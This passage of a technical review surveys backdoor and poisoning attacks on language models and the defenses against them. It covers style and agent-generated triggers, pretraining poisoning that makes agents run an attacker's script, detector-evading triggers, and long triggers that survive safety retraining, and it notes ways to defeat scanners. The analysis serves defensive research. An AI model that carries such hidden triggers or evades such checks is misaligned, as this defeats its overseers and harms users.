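| ChatGPT paraphrase | 54.5–98.5% | 15–97.5% | 0–0.5% |
| Bible | 97–100% | 1–2.5% | 0% |
| Shakespeare | 94–98.5% | 0.5–3.5% | 0.5–1% |
| Poetry | 93.5–100% | 3–17% | 0–1% |
| Informal | 81.5–92% | 2–9.5% | 1.5–2.5% |
| Structure | 86.5–100% | 2.5–36.5% | 0.5–1% |
| Legal | 88–97.5% | 11–73.5% | 0.5% |

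The Bible and Shakespeare styles rarely activate the backdoor by accident, presumably because customers don't write like that. Legal and Structure are closer to business writing and misfire much more often in some models. The ChatGPT paraphrase, which follows BGMAttack, is the least usable trigger because it activated the backdoor on more than 70% of ordinary tickets in three of the four models. Those models had learned to treat polished prose, or something close to it, as the trigger.

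The Legal backdoor in Llama 3.1 misfired on 13% of ordinary Alpaca requests but on 73.5% of tickets. The ChatGPT paraphrase never misfired on more than 12% of Alpaca requests. An attacker could not have predicted these rates from the training data, because a style that is rare in one setting can be normal in another, and this attacker doesn't know where the model will be used.

The writing styles least likely to activate a backdoor by accident are also the ones a human reader would notice first. A support ticket in biblical English might pass every automatic filter and still puzzle the employee who opens it. Wei and colleagues call their style triggers imperceptible, but they tested stealth only with automatic methods.

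The hidden-prompt version worked less consistently. On the same tickets, attacks using the six styles succeeded 23% to 41% of the time on Phi-4. On GPT-3.5, success rates ranged from 3% for Shakespeare to 94.5% for Structure. On GPT-4, they ranged from 59.5% to 91.5%, with no false triggers. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the stronger model's better understanding of text. This is plausible because the model has to recognize a style from a description and a few examples, without any training on it.

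### Fluency scores and defenses for BadStyle

Several of the styles had lower perplexity than the original text. On Alpaca, requests in the Structure style averaged 10.75, compared with 19.12 for the originals, while rare words and fixed sentences scored much higher than the styles. However, these scores probably favor the styles, because Llama 3.1 both wrote the styled requests and computed their perplexity.

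On Alpaca, ONION flagged somewhat more styled requests with Mistral as the scorer than with Llama 3.1, but the great majority still passed. The share flagged rose from 1% to 6.5% for Poetry, from 2% to 6.5% for Shakespeare and from 7% to 11% for Informal. Neither scorer flagged any Bible requests.

BAIT, a scanner that examines the model's output instead of its input, did much better at first. It looks for a sequence that the model produces with suspicious consistency across harmless inputs. Wei and colleagues scanned 360 backdoored models, covering all nine triggers in the table. BAIT recovered the real payload in 91% of them, so hiding the trigger in a style did not hide the payload. When they added the same harmless opening sentence to every training response as a decoy, BAIT's detection rate fell to 32%, while the average success rate of the attacks fell by at most 3.4 points in any of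 the four models.

### Automating the poisoned samples

In BadStyle, the attacker has to choose a style and adjust the rewriting instructions by hand. *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) automates the whole process with an agent, a language model that carries out a task in several steps. The agent proposes a trigger phrase that suits a topic, writes the poisoned samples, and checks whether each one reads naturally and contains the payload. It revises weak samples up to three times, discards those that still fail, and then starts the fine-tuning. Other attackers train the generator against a detector.

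The triggers are ordinary phrases. In one test, requests that mentioned "fast food" made the model recommend McDonald's. The attacker wants to reach everyone who asks about fast food, so accidental activation is not a drawback. With 100 poisoned samples mixed into 1,000 clean ones, the attack worked 82% to 93% of the time on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With 200 poisoned samples, it worked 94% to 96% of the time. The whole process took about 21 minutes on one graphics processor.

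Handmade triggers succeeded about as often as the agent's, so the agent's advantage was mainly that its poisoned prompts were harder to detect. GPT-4, acting as a judge, detected 5% to 8% of them, compared with 40% to 70% of those from the subtler handmade attacks and nearly all of those with crude rare-word triggers. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, a model from the same developer as the judge, which may have made the judge less likely to flag the agent's prompts.

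Li, Li and colleagues also say the agent's backdoors are harder to remove than handmade ones, but their figures don't clearly support this. After each of four defenses, the agent's attacks still succeeded 69% to 93% of the time on the two main tasks, compared with 64% to 96% for handmade attacks.

The agent did worst on long inputs. In one task, a model reviewed scientific papers, and the trigger was supposed to make it recommend acceptance. Even with half of the training data poisoned, a trigger sentence in the abstract worked only 56% of the time. A longer trigger passage did no better, at 51%. Li, Li and colleagues suggest that the length of the papers weakens the trigger's influence, which would mean that long text around a trigger can make an attack less effective.

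### Fixed triggers in pretraining data

A style trigger needs the poisoned texts to share a feature, but a fixed trigger, such as a rare string, needs the text around it to vary so that the trigger is the only reliable cue for the payload. If every poisoned document were about cooking, a model could link the payload to cooking as easily as to the trigger. It might then produce the payload on recipes that lack the trigger and fail to produce it when the trigger appears in an email.

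In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) got this variety from existing text, without a generator. Each poisoned document opens with up to 1,000 characters from a real public document, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The model is meant to learn to produce gibberish when it sees the trigger and to write normally otherwise.

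The experiments used 72 models trained from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for efficient training. At that ratio, the largest models received more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The other half had 600 million or 2 billion parameters and were trained on either half or double the usual amount for their size. The measure of success was the increase in the perplexity of each model's output when the trigger was present. An increase of 50 indicated a noticeable breakdown.

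With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Success in these experiments depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage, which would make large models harder to poison.

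The results are less informative about the opening text, because the experiments varied the number, share and timing of the poisoned samples but not whether the openings differed from one another. The openings could also be very short, since their length was chosen at random from a range starting at zero. A perplexity filter would easily find the documents whatever their openings, because random tokens make up a large part of each one.

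In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues used a payload that reads naturally. They continued the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on ordinary texts that switched from English to German after a trigger at a random position. The backdoor's success rate came close to 100%, and again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples. But fine-tuning on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, a stand-in for the safety training that chatbots receive, brought the success rate close to zero. The 250-document result therefore applies to a freshly pretrained model and may not carry over to a finished product.

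### Varied documents around a fixed link

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a pretraining backdoor could survive all later stages of training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that types commands on a user's computer, using only clean data for fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it.

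Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the poisoned documents. The team kept the link between trigger and payload fixed and varied everything around it. They listed 20 technical domains, each with 500 topics, and 50 kinds of document, such as changelogs, forum answers and manual pages. This gives 500,000 combinations of topic and document type, which is roughly the number of documents needed to fill 0.1% of the training data.

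They compared two ways of presenting the link between the trigger and the command. "Declarations" state in ordinary prose that the trigger calls for the command, as if documenting how a system works. "Demonstrations" are sample conversations where a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. They also used two triggers. One was a rare string of punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request.

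The table shows the results for declarations after all the training stages. In the "any of 32" columns, a request counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts contained the command.

| Model size (parameters) | File path, any of 32 | File path, per attempt | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
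| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

These figures are averages of three training runs, which sometimes differed widely. The 51.9% average for the 1.7-billion-parameter model comes from runs ranging from 24% to 84%. Average success still rose with model size for both triggers, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on normal tasks.

The gap between the two triggers may not come from the triggers alone. The file-path requests asked for help with setting up systems, where downloading and running a script is a plausible answer. The rare-string requests were for unrelated tasks, and the team had removed any that involved downloading or installing software. The tests for false triggers also don't show how a model would respond to a setup request that mentions another company's path. Poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts on requests without a trigger,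 but these were general command-line tasks and the rare-string tasks with the string removed.

The evidence that variety helped is indirect. The backdoor worked on test requests whose topics and styles the poisoned documents had not covered. It also worked with new paths, where the largest model's success rate after fine-tuning was 92.0%, compared with 92.2% for paths from the poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues did not train a model on uniform documents for comparison, so nobody knows how much variety helped.

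The demonstrations also covered many topics and used 32 conversation formats, but the largest model trained on them produced the command for only 3.2% of file-path requests and 0% of rare-string requests, even with 32 attempts, so variety alone was not enough. Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a habit that later clean conversations overwrite, while declarations teach a supposed fact that those conversations never contradict. The declarations also came in more kinds of document (50 compared with 20), which may have contributed to the difference.

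Smaller doses had little effect. With 2,500 declarations, the largest model produced the command for 1.4% of rare-string requests, and with 250 documents no model the team tested did so for either trigger. So 250 documents is not a general threshold for poisoning a model. This does not contradict the result of Souly and colleagues, who measured a simpler payload before any later training.

Hu and colleagues argue that declarations are hard for a data filter to detect because they read like ordinary technical writing and follow no fixed format. But their payload, a single command with one web address, appears throughout the poisoned text. A search for addresses that recur unusually often might find it without examining the prose, at least among 500,000 documents. BadStyle has the same weakness because every poisoned answer ends with the same sentence, whatever the style of the request.

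## Poisoned text optimised against detectors, and checks on the model itself

Text from a large language model often passes a perplexity filter because it is well written. An attacker can also optimise the poisoned text to evade detection. AdvBDGen does this by training a language model to write triggers that a weak detector misses, so that each prompt gets a different trigger. SteganoBackdoor produces fluent training sentences that never contain the trigger.

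Both attacks make inspecting text less useful, so several research groups have instead developed checks on the model's weights, its behaviour or its confidence in its own output.

### How AdvBDGen trains its generator

*AdvBDGen* (Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) targets preference training, in which developers teach a chatbot which of two answers to a prompt is better. The attacker supplies some of the training data and can edit prompts and swap the labels "better" and "worse", but can't write new answers or access the model. The attacker wants the model to give a harmful answer to any prompt that contains the trigger. This is harder to teach than a fixed sentence, because the answer has to suit each prompt.

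A language model called the generator rewrites each prompt to include a trigger. Two other models, called discriminators, learn to tell rewritten prompts from originals. The strong one has 7 billion parameters and the weak one has 1.1 billion. The generator writes two versions of each prompt and learns to prefer the one with the higher score:

score = similarity − α × (strong discriminator's error) + β × (weak discriminator's error)

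Similarity measures how close the new prompt is in meaning to the original, and α and β weight the other two terms. (The paper prints the last two signs reversed, which contradicts its own description.) A rewrite scores well if it keeps the prompt's meaning, the strong model recognises it and the weak model misses it.

Suppose that α and β are both 1, and that one rewrite adds a stock phrase that both discriminators recognise. With a similarity of 0.95 and two errors of 0.05, it scores 0.95. A second rewrite has a similarity of 0.90, an error of 0.10 for the strong model and an error of 0.60 for the weak one. It scores 1.40, so the generator learns to prefer it. (These numbers are invented.)

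Each prompt gets its own trigger because of the weak discriminator. When Pathmanathan and colleagues used only one discriminator, the generator put the same few words in front of every prompt, since a repeated phrase is the easiest pattern to recognise. A small model can learn a repeated phrase too, so this strategy scores badly once the weak discriminator is added. The generator does better with patterns that the larger model learns sooner than the small one, and these depended on the prompt. In one version, the generator opened each prompt with a short phrase about something related to the request, and in another it reworded the whole prompt informally.

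The weak model's disadvantage is temporary. In a run where the weak discriminator had 2.8 billion parameters, both discriminators eventually learned to recognise the triggers. A defender with enough of the generator's output could therefore probably train a small model to detect it.

### AdvBDGen's success and resistance to removal

Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned 1% to 5% of about 75,000 training examples and trained Mistral 7B on the result. They compared AdvBDGen with a fixed sentence, "Now answer the question", placed at the start of each poisoned prompt. The last two columns show success after the team gave the poisoned model further safety training.

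| Share poisoned | AdvBDGen | Fixed sentence | AdvBDGen, after safety training | Fixed sentence, after safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29% | 50% | 22% | 26% |
| 3% | 46% | 58% | 35% | 37% |
| 4% | 49% | 61% | 35% | 43% |
| 5% | 57% | 64% | 47% | 44% |

Before safety training, AdvBDGen's trigger had a lower success rate than the other trigger at every poisoning rate, by 7 points at 5% and by 21 points at 1%, although the paper calls the two equally effective. Even a clean model would have a success rate above zero. A separate model scored how harmless each answer was, and an attack succeeded if the trigger lowered the score by more than one standard deviation above the average difference in a clean model. If those differences follow a bell curve, about 16% of a clean model's answers would count as successes.

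AdvBDGen's main advantage is that the attacker can easily produce more triggers. Pathmanathan and colleagues generated 100 new rewrites for each of 512 test prompts. Between 40% and 60% of them activated the backdoor, compared with 10% to 20% for an ordinary informal paraphraser. At the generator's most random setting, 99% of the rewrites were unique and more than 40% still activated the backdoor. A defender who blocked the triggers they had seen would therefore leave many others.

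It also makes the backdoor harder to remove. In trigger removal, the defender attaches known triggers to clean prompts and retrains the model to prefer the safe answers. If the trigger is a fixed sentence, the defender has to find only that one. AdvBDGen's backdoor kept more of its effect than the fixed-sentence backdoor did, even when the defender had found 1,000 of AdvBDGen's triggers. This test used a version of AdvBDGen that always puts the trigger at the start of the prompt, which should have made removal easier.

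Latent adversarial training worked much better. It disturbs the model's internal representations during training and teaches the model to answer safely despite this, so the defender doesn't need to know any triggers. In the AAAI-26 version of the paper, Pathmanathan and colleagues report that it greatly weakened both kinds of backdoor. However, the defender has to retrain the model, which may then perform somewhat worse on ordinary tasks.

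### The perplexity comparison

Pathmanathan and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2 and with Gemma 2B, a small Google model. Prompts with AdvBDGen triggers and prompts with the fixed sentence both scored about the same as the original prompts, so the optimisation gave AdvBDGen no advantage over an ordinary sentence on this measure.

A filter that counts repeated word sequences easily caught the fixed sentence, which appeared in every poisoned prompt, but AdvBDGen's triggers did not stand out. Rare-word triggers also passed this filter, but they failed the perplexity test because their perplexity was high. Of the three, only AdvBDGen passed both tests.

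Repetition within prompts may have lowered AdvBDGen's perplexity scores. In many of the printed examples from one generator, much of the user's request appears twice, and the second copy is easy to predict. A search for duplicated text would find these examples, but the informal rewrites from a second generator don't repeat the request this way.

### SteganoBackdoor: training text without the trigger

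AdvBDGen's triggers vary, but the poisoned data still contains examples of them. In *SteganoBackdoor*, Xue, Zhang and Xie (2025) kept the trigger out of the poisoned training sentences entirely. They imagined a data supplier who secretly works for a company or public figure and wants a text classifier to label any text containing a certain name or common phrase, such as "James Bond", as positive.

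This can work because training on a sentence changes the model's weights, and different sentences can change them in similar ways. The attacker starts with a sentence that contains the name and has the wrong label. A program then replaces its words one at a time, looking for a sentence without the name that has a similar effect on the weights. It tries to minimise a total with three parts:

L = L_p + λ_f × L_f + λ_o × L_o

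L_p is low if training on the sentence would raise the model's confidence in the attacker's label when the name appears in other texts. L_f penalises poor fluency and stays near zero until the sentence's perplexity exceeds a threshold based on clean data. L_o penalises words whose representations in the model are similar to that of the name. The two λ values weight the penalties.

At first, most of the effect comes from the name. As the program replaces the name and other influential words, the effect spreads over the rest of the sentence, until no word contributes much more than the others. Deleting one word then reveals little. Because the sentence lacks the name, it also doesn't activate the backdoor when a defender feeds it to the poisoned model.

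### Poisoning budgets and data filters

Xue and colleagues first added 50 poisoned sentences to a set of 67,349 film-review texts (0.07%) or 13,240 tweets (0.4%). They tested 20 combinations of trigger and model, with models from BERT up to 14 billion parameters. They compared their attack with a version of BadNL that leaves the name in the text, and with CDPA, an earlier attack that removes the name but doesn't optimise for fluency.

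| Attack | Name in poisoned text | Success without filters | Success after filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNL | Yes | 90% to over 99% | 0–48% |
| CDPA | No | 39–87% | 5–57% |
| SteganoBackdoor | No | 79% to over 99% | 57% to over 99% |

The data passed through five filters in turn. One was a variant of ONION, and the other four tested how the poisoned model reacted to each training text, for example by rewording the text or mixing it with another. The test favored the defender, because the filters could use the poisoned model itself and clean texts stayed in the data even if a filter flagged them.

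Fluency helped only when the name was also hidden. In four further tests, Xue and colleagues counted how many of the 50 poisoned sentences survived the filters. When the sentences were fluent but contained the name, 3 to 13 survived. When the program removed words resembling the name but ignored fluency, 4 to 13 survived. When it removed those words and kept the sentences fluent, 23 to 33 survived, and 36 to 45 survived when it also limited the replacements to suitable dictionary words.

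On BERT and the related model RoBERTa, SteganoBackdoor needed 60 to 90 poisoned sentences to succeed 99% of the time for film reviews and tweets, and 750 to 780 for a set of 120,000 news articles. An attack that uses machine paraphrasing as its trigger needed 70 to 190 for the reviews and tweets, and more than 1,600 for the news articles. After filtering, SteganoBackdoor still succeeded 80% to 92% of the time, while none of the five rival attacks exceeded about 60%.

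SteganoBackdoor depends heavily on knowing the target model. Xue and colleagues conclude that it works only on models with the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Poisoned sentences carried over between two Qwen models that share a tokenizer, with success rates above 97%. But sentences made for the base version of RoBERTa worked only 5.6% of the time on the large version, which has the same tokenizer. A shared tokenizer seems to be necessary but not always sufficient.

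The labels may also reveal the attack. In one simplified example from the paper, "james bond is a bad guy" becomes "samsung phone is a bad guy", still labeled "positive". None of the five filters checks whether a label suits its text. Such a check might catch some poisoned sentences, though ordinary labeling mistakes would make 50 of them hard to find among 67,349.

### CLIBE: testing for triggers without fixed wording

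A defender who can't find the poisoned text can examine the finished model instead. Older scanners search for words that push many inputs towards one label, which works badly if the trigger is a writing style. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids searching for the trigger.

CLIBE starts with ordinary texts that the model classifies confidently, such as negative film reviews. It makes a small change to the weights in one layer so that the model labels up to 80 of these reviews as positive. Then it checks whether the same change has a similar effect on other negative reviews. A backdoored model already has a strong route from the trigger to the attacker's label, and a small change to the weights can activate that route without the trigger. The change should therefore affect new reviews more consistently than it would in a clean model.

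To measure this, CLIBE calculates how far each new review's score for the target label is above or below the best score for any other label. It sorts these differences into intervals and computes their entropy, a measure of how spread out they are:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of differences in interval i. The entropy is 0 if all the differences fall in one interval and 2.30 if they spread evenly over ten. CLIBE flags a model if the entropy is below 2.0 for any pair of original and target labels. In one comparison, the entropy was 1.11 for a backdoored toxicity classifier and 2.89 for a clean one.

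Zeng and colleagues tested three kinds of trigger on BERT and RoBERTa models for four classification tasks. The triggers were a continuation generated by PPLM (as in Hidden Backdoors), a writing style (formal, lyrics or poetry) and a particular sentence structure. The table shows the share of backdoored models detected by CLIBE and by PICCOLO and DBS, two scanners that search for trigger words. Each range covers eight combinations of model and task, with 40 backdoored models per combination.

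| Trigger | CLIBE | PICCOLO | DBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated continuation | 90–100% | 0–93% | 15–100% |
| Writing style | 85–100% | 0–45% | 0–100% |
| Sentence structure | 75–100% | 0–68% | 0–50% |

CLIBE flagged at most 10% of clean models in any combination. It did worse on backdoors that affect texts from only one original class, detecting 96% of those triggered by style, 75% of those triggered by generated continuations and 58% of those triggered by sentence structure.

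Poisoning less data helped the attacker evade detection only a little. In toxicity classifiers with generated triggers, CLIBE detected at least 90% of models when the attacker poisoned 4% or 10% of the data, and 80% when the share was 1% or 2%. Reducing the share from 10% to 1% also lowered the attack's success rate from 97% to 85%.

To use CLIBE, a defender needs the model's weights and general text that includes the model's subject matter, but does not need poisoned examples. Zeng and colleagues used it to scan 49 models on the sharing site Hugging Face and found one that probably had a backdoor. Their main tests covered classifiers, but they also extended the method to models that write toxic text.

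### ConfGuard: watching the model's confidence

ConfGuard needs much less access to the model than CLIBE. It monitors the probability that a chatbot assigns to each token it writes, and stops the answer if more than ten tokens in a row have a probability above 0.99. The count resets whenever a token's probability is 0.99 or lower.

The method relies on the payload being the same every time. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples and the model sees each example three times, it sees the payload 3,000 times but each clean answer only three times. Wang and colleagues found that a backdoored model consequently reproduces the payload with unusually steady confidence. In ordinary answers, the model's confidence usually drops at points where several words would fit.

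The tests of ConfGuard covered three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and used rare words, a sentence structure and three writing styles as triggers. ConfGuard's average detection rates ranged from 94% to 99.8% across the models and datasets. On the main Llama tests, ONION detected at most 20% of the attacks that used a writing style. ConfGuard works equally well with fluent triggers because it never examines the prompt. It increased the average response time from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds.

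False alarms were a bigger problem. Their average rate was between 1.4% and 9.4% in most tests but reached 18.6% for Qwen on one set of multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen was trained on similar questions and was therefore unusually confident about ordinary answers.

An attacker could avoid the long confident run by using a payload that varies. AdvBDGen's payload already varies because each harmful answer has to fit its prompt. Wang and colleagues tested only fixed payloads, such as a command or a website recommendation, and poisoned 10% of the data in all their main tests.

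### Reading a trigger from the weights

CLIBE and ConfGuard can reveal a backdoor without identifying its trigger. Khilar showed that a defender can sometimes also find part of the trigger, without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, then measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. If fine-tuning taught the model to look for a particular word, the difference in the early layers should act unusually strongly on that word.

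The raw measurements are almost useless, because fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others even without a backdoor. Two unrelated clean models ranked the tokens in similar orders, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its average in several clean fine-tuned models:

z = (score in suspect model − average in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

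After discarding punctuation and short fragments, the method picks the token with the highest z as the best candidate. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. Across two small model families, the top candidate was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models. When the attacker left the early layers unchanged during fine-tuning, the method still succeeded in 12 of 14.

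Khilar also found two ways to defeat the method. In the first, the attacker leaves more layers unchanged than the method scans, then adds other changes to some of them. The method failed on all 16 models altered this way. When those changes were random noise, the backdoor still worked every time. In the second, the attacker adds the defender's measure to the training objective as a penalty. The method then failed at every penalty strength, while the backdoor and normal performance were unaffected. The trigger still ranked first in some individual parts of these models, but a different token had the highest score overall.

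The defender needs the suspect model's weights, the original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of the original. Finding the trigger this way doesn't remove the backdoor, since resetting all the scanned weights left the backdoor's success rate at 97%. The experiments used short phrases as triggers. A style trigger has no particular word for the method to find, although the method might pick up a word typical of the style.

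### What ToxScreen tests

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue that defenders often have less information than such methods assume. Their benchmark contains about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The defender has the weights and knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean reference model and doesn't know whether a backdoor exists.

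The benchmark includes five kinds of trigger:

- a single token, "pls"
- a phrase giving the year
- a name that the training data contains only in other forms, such as "President Biden" for "Joe Biden"
- a paraphrase of the whole request in Gen-Z language
- the discussion of a particular person, without any added marker

The simplest method worked best. Hughes and colleagues added about 24,000 candidate tokens to test prompts, one at a time, and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. This recovered the planted trigger wherever the backdoor was effective. Three methods that use the model's gradients to search for a trigger never recovered it, and instead found generic text that made the model misbehave.

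Hughes and colleagues included the real trigger in the list of candidates, so their successful result shows that a trigger stands out once a defender tries it, but not that a defender would think to try it. A defender can easily include a single-token trigger in a search of the vocabulary, but there are far too many possible phrases to test them all.

This search is poorly suited to finding paraphrase triggers, because they change the wording of the whole request. Adding one token can't reproduce that, though a slang word might partly activate the backdoor. To test for a style directly, a defender would have to rewrite the prompts in many styles. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably exposes every backdoor. They suggest being suspicious of a model that is unusually easy to provoke into bad behaviour, even if nobody can find the trigger.

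### Choosing a check

The checks differ in what the defender must have and in what they can find.

| Check | What the defender needs | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger removal | Ability to retrain the model, clean preference data, known triggers | Nothing; it weakens a backdoor whose trigger is known |
| Latent adversarial training | Ability to retrain the model | Nothing; it weakens backdoors without identifying them |
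| CLIBE | Weights, general text on the model's subject | A label that a small weight change makes too easy to reach |
| ConfGuard | Probability of each output token | A fixed payload |
| Reading the weights | Weights, original model, about five clean fine-tuned versions | A word in the trigger |
| Token search in ToxScreen | Ability to run the model, test prompts, a way to score the bad behaviour | A trigger on the list of candidates |

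AdvBDGen would be hard to detect with most of these checks. Its harmful answers vary, so there is no fixed payload for ConfGuard to detect. Its triggers also vary, so searching for one word may fail. Of the defenses in the table, only latent adversarial training greatly weakened AdvBDGen in tests.

SteganoBackdoor has the opposite weakness. Its training data doesn't contain the trigger, but the trained model reacts to an ordinary name. A defender who suspects someone has paid to bias the model could insert likely names into test sentences and see which change the label. Xue and colleagues tested only filters on the training data, so their results don't show how well the backdoor would survive such a search.

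## Triggers longer than the request they accompany

A developer who suspects a backdoor can retrain the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, without knowing the trigger. *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections* (Cao, Cao and Chen, 2023) tested whether a backdoor survives this retraining better if the trigger is longer than the user's request. The tests used Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, which are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. However, a 2026 survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, still repeats the paper's explanation.

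### Safety retraining with short and long triggers

The attacker fine-tunes a safety-trained model to answer harmful requests that include the trigger and to refuse them otherwise. A safety audit that doesn't use the trigger will find nothing wrong. Cao and colleagues built the poisoned data from 20 harmful requests. Each request appeared twice, once with the trigger and an answer and once with a refusal and no trigger. They added 400 to 1,000 ordinary conversations.

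The short triggers were three unrelated words or a three-word proverb, placed after the request. The long triggers were about 30 unrelated words or a Shakespeare passage of similar length, with part before the request and the rest after it.

Retraining used 20 refusals, plus 400 ordinary conversations for the Llama models. Its three strengths differed in the number of passes through the data. The table shows the attack success rate on 300 new harmful requests, as judged by GPT-4.

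| Model | Trigger | Before retraining | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | Short phrase | 98.3% | 0.7% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Llama-2-13b | Short words | 97.3% | 24% | 7% | 2.7% |
| Llama-2-13b | Long words | 98.7% | 59.3% | 52.3% | 25.3% |
| Llama-2-13b | Long sentence | 99% | 93% | 91% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5 | Short phrase | 83.3% | 16.7% | 14.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Short words | 95% | 91.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
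| GPT-3.5 | Long words | 91% | 94.3% | 88.7% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | Long sentence | 96% | 95.7% | 81.7% | 72% |

On Llama-2-13b, every trigger worked at least 97% of the time before retraining, and length made a clear difference only afterwards. Coherent text also did much better than random words on this model, but on GPT-3.5 the two long triggers lasted about equally well.

Heavier retraining would presumably weaken the long triggers further, but it also makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. After heavy retraining, scores on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, were 9% to 25% below those of the original models. Planting the backdoor had already lowered the scores by 5% to 9%, so retraining caused only part of the drop.

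### Position, length and style

In the main comparison, the short triggers came after the request and the long ones surrounded it, so length and position changed together. Cao and colleagues separated the two factors in a further test on Llama-2-7b, which used five styles of trigger (common words, rare words, news, poetry and Shakespeare) at three lengths and in three positions. The table gives the average success rate across the styles after light retraining.

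| Trigger length | Before the request | After the request | Split around the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 tokens | 29.7% | 40% | 78.3% |
| 40–50 tokens | 33.7% | 62.3% | 93.0% |
| 60–70 tokens | 65.3% | 76% | 93.7% |

Longer triggers lasted better in every position, so length matters in this setting. But splitting a trigger of 20 to 30 tokens around the request helped about as much as lengthening it to 60 or 70 tokens and leaving it at the end. The main comparison therefore exaggerates the effect of length alone.

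The evidence on style is weaker. After medium retraining, the best coherent triggers did better than the best random-word triggers, and coherent triggers of 60 to 70 tokens averaged above 85%. However, the comparison is between the best of three coherent styles and the best of two random ones, which gives the coherent styles an extra chance to do well.

### Does the trigger dominate the model's activations?

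Cao and colleagues explain persistence by how the model represents the text internally. Each layer of the model produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations. To compare two such lists, a and b, they used cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Cao and colleagues took the activations at the last token of a harmful request with the trigger, and compared them with the activations for the request alone and for the trigger alone. The similarity is 1 if two lists of activations point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The table shows the similarities at layer 20 for two models with 7 billion parameters, next to the success rates after retraining. Vicuna is a chatbot based on Llama 2.

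| Model and trigger | Similarity to request alone | Similarity to trigger alone | Success after light retraining | Success after heavy retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, short phrase | 0.94 | 0.49 | 3% | 1.3% |
| Llama 2, short words | 0.87 | 0.56 | 42% | 0.7% |
| Vicuna, short words | 0.73 | 0.64 | 60% | 40% |
| Llama 2, long words | 0.52 | 0.81 | 89.3% | 51.3% |
| Vicuna, long sentence | 0.51 | 0.72 | 91.7% | 81.7% |
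| Llama 2, long sentence | 0.46 | 0.84 | 91% | 25.3% |

When the trigger is short, the model represents the triggered request much as it represents the request alone, so retraining it to refuse the request alone also teaches it to refuse the triggered version. With a long trigger, the activations mostly reflect the trigger, which never appears in the retraining data. The refusal then generalizes less well to the triggered request, and the backdoor survives.

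After light retraining, the results for these six backdoors fit the explanation closely. The less a triggered request resembled the plain one, the more often the attack still worked, with a trivial exception at the bottom of the table. The results fit less closely after heavy retraining. The Shakespeare passage in Llama 2 was the least similar to the request, but it worked only half as often as the random words.

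This correlation does not show that low similarity causes persistence, because the triggers also differed in length, wording and sometimes position. A longer trigger gives the model more words to recognize, which could make the backdoor more durable regardless of the activations. A better test would compare triggers of the same length and position that differ in similarity, or alter the activations directly. Cao and colleagues did neither, and they present the link as a conjecture that led them to try long triggers.

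Later attacks show that a backdoor can persist without a long trigger. In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a trigger word or phrase and reached an average success rate of 93.9% on eight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The attack also got past all seven defenses they tried. In almost the reverse of the 2023 approach, they made the poisoned samples resemble the refusals used in safety training, partly by delaying the harmful part of the answer, so that retraining would have less of a difference to correct.

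*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) attributes backdoor persistence to optimising the trigger. In its tests on film reviews, further training on clean data cut the success rate of unoptimised triggers to below 5% in two small models, while optimised triggers remained effective.

### Incomplete long triggers

A long trigger can still work after some of its words are deleted. Cao and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7b, before any retraining, by deleting a different random selection of words from the Shakespeare passage for each test request.

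| Share of trigger words deleted | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 96.3% |
| 25% | 86.7% |
| 50% | 63.3% |
| 75% | 8.3% |
| 100% | 0% |

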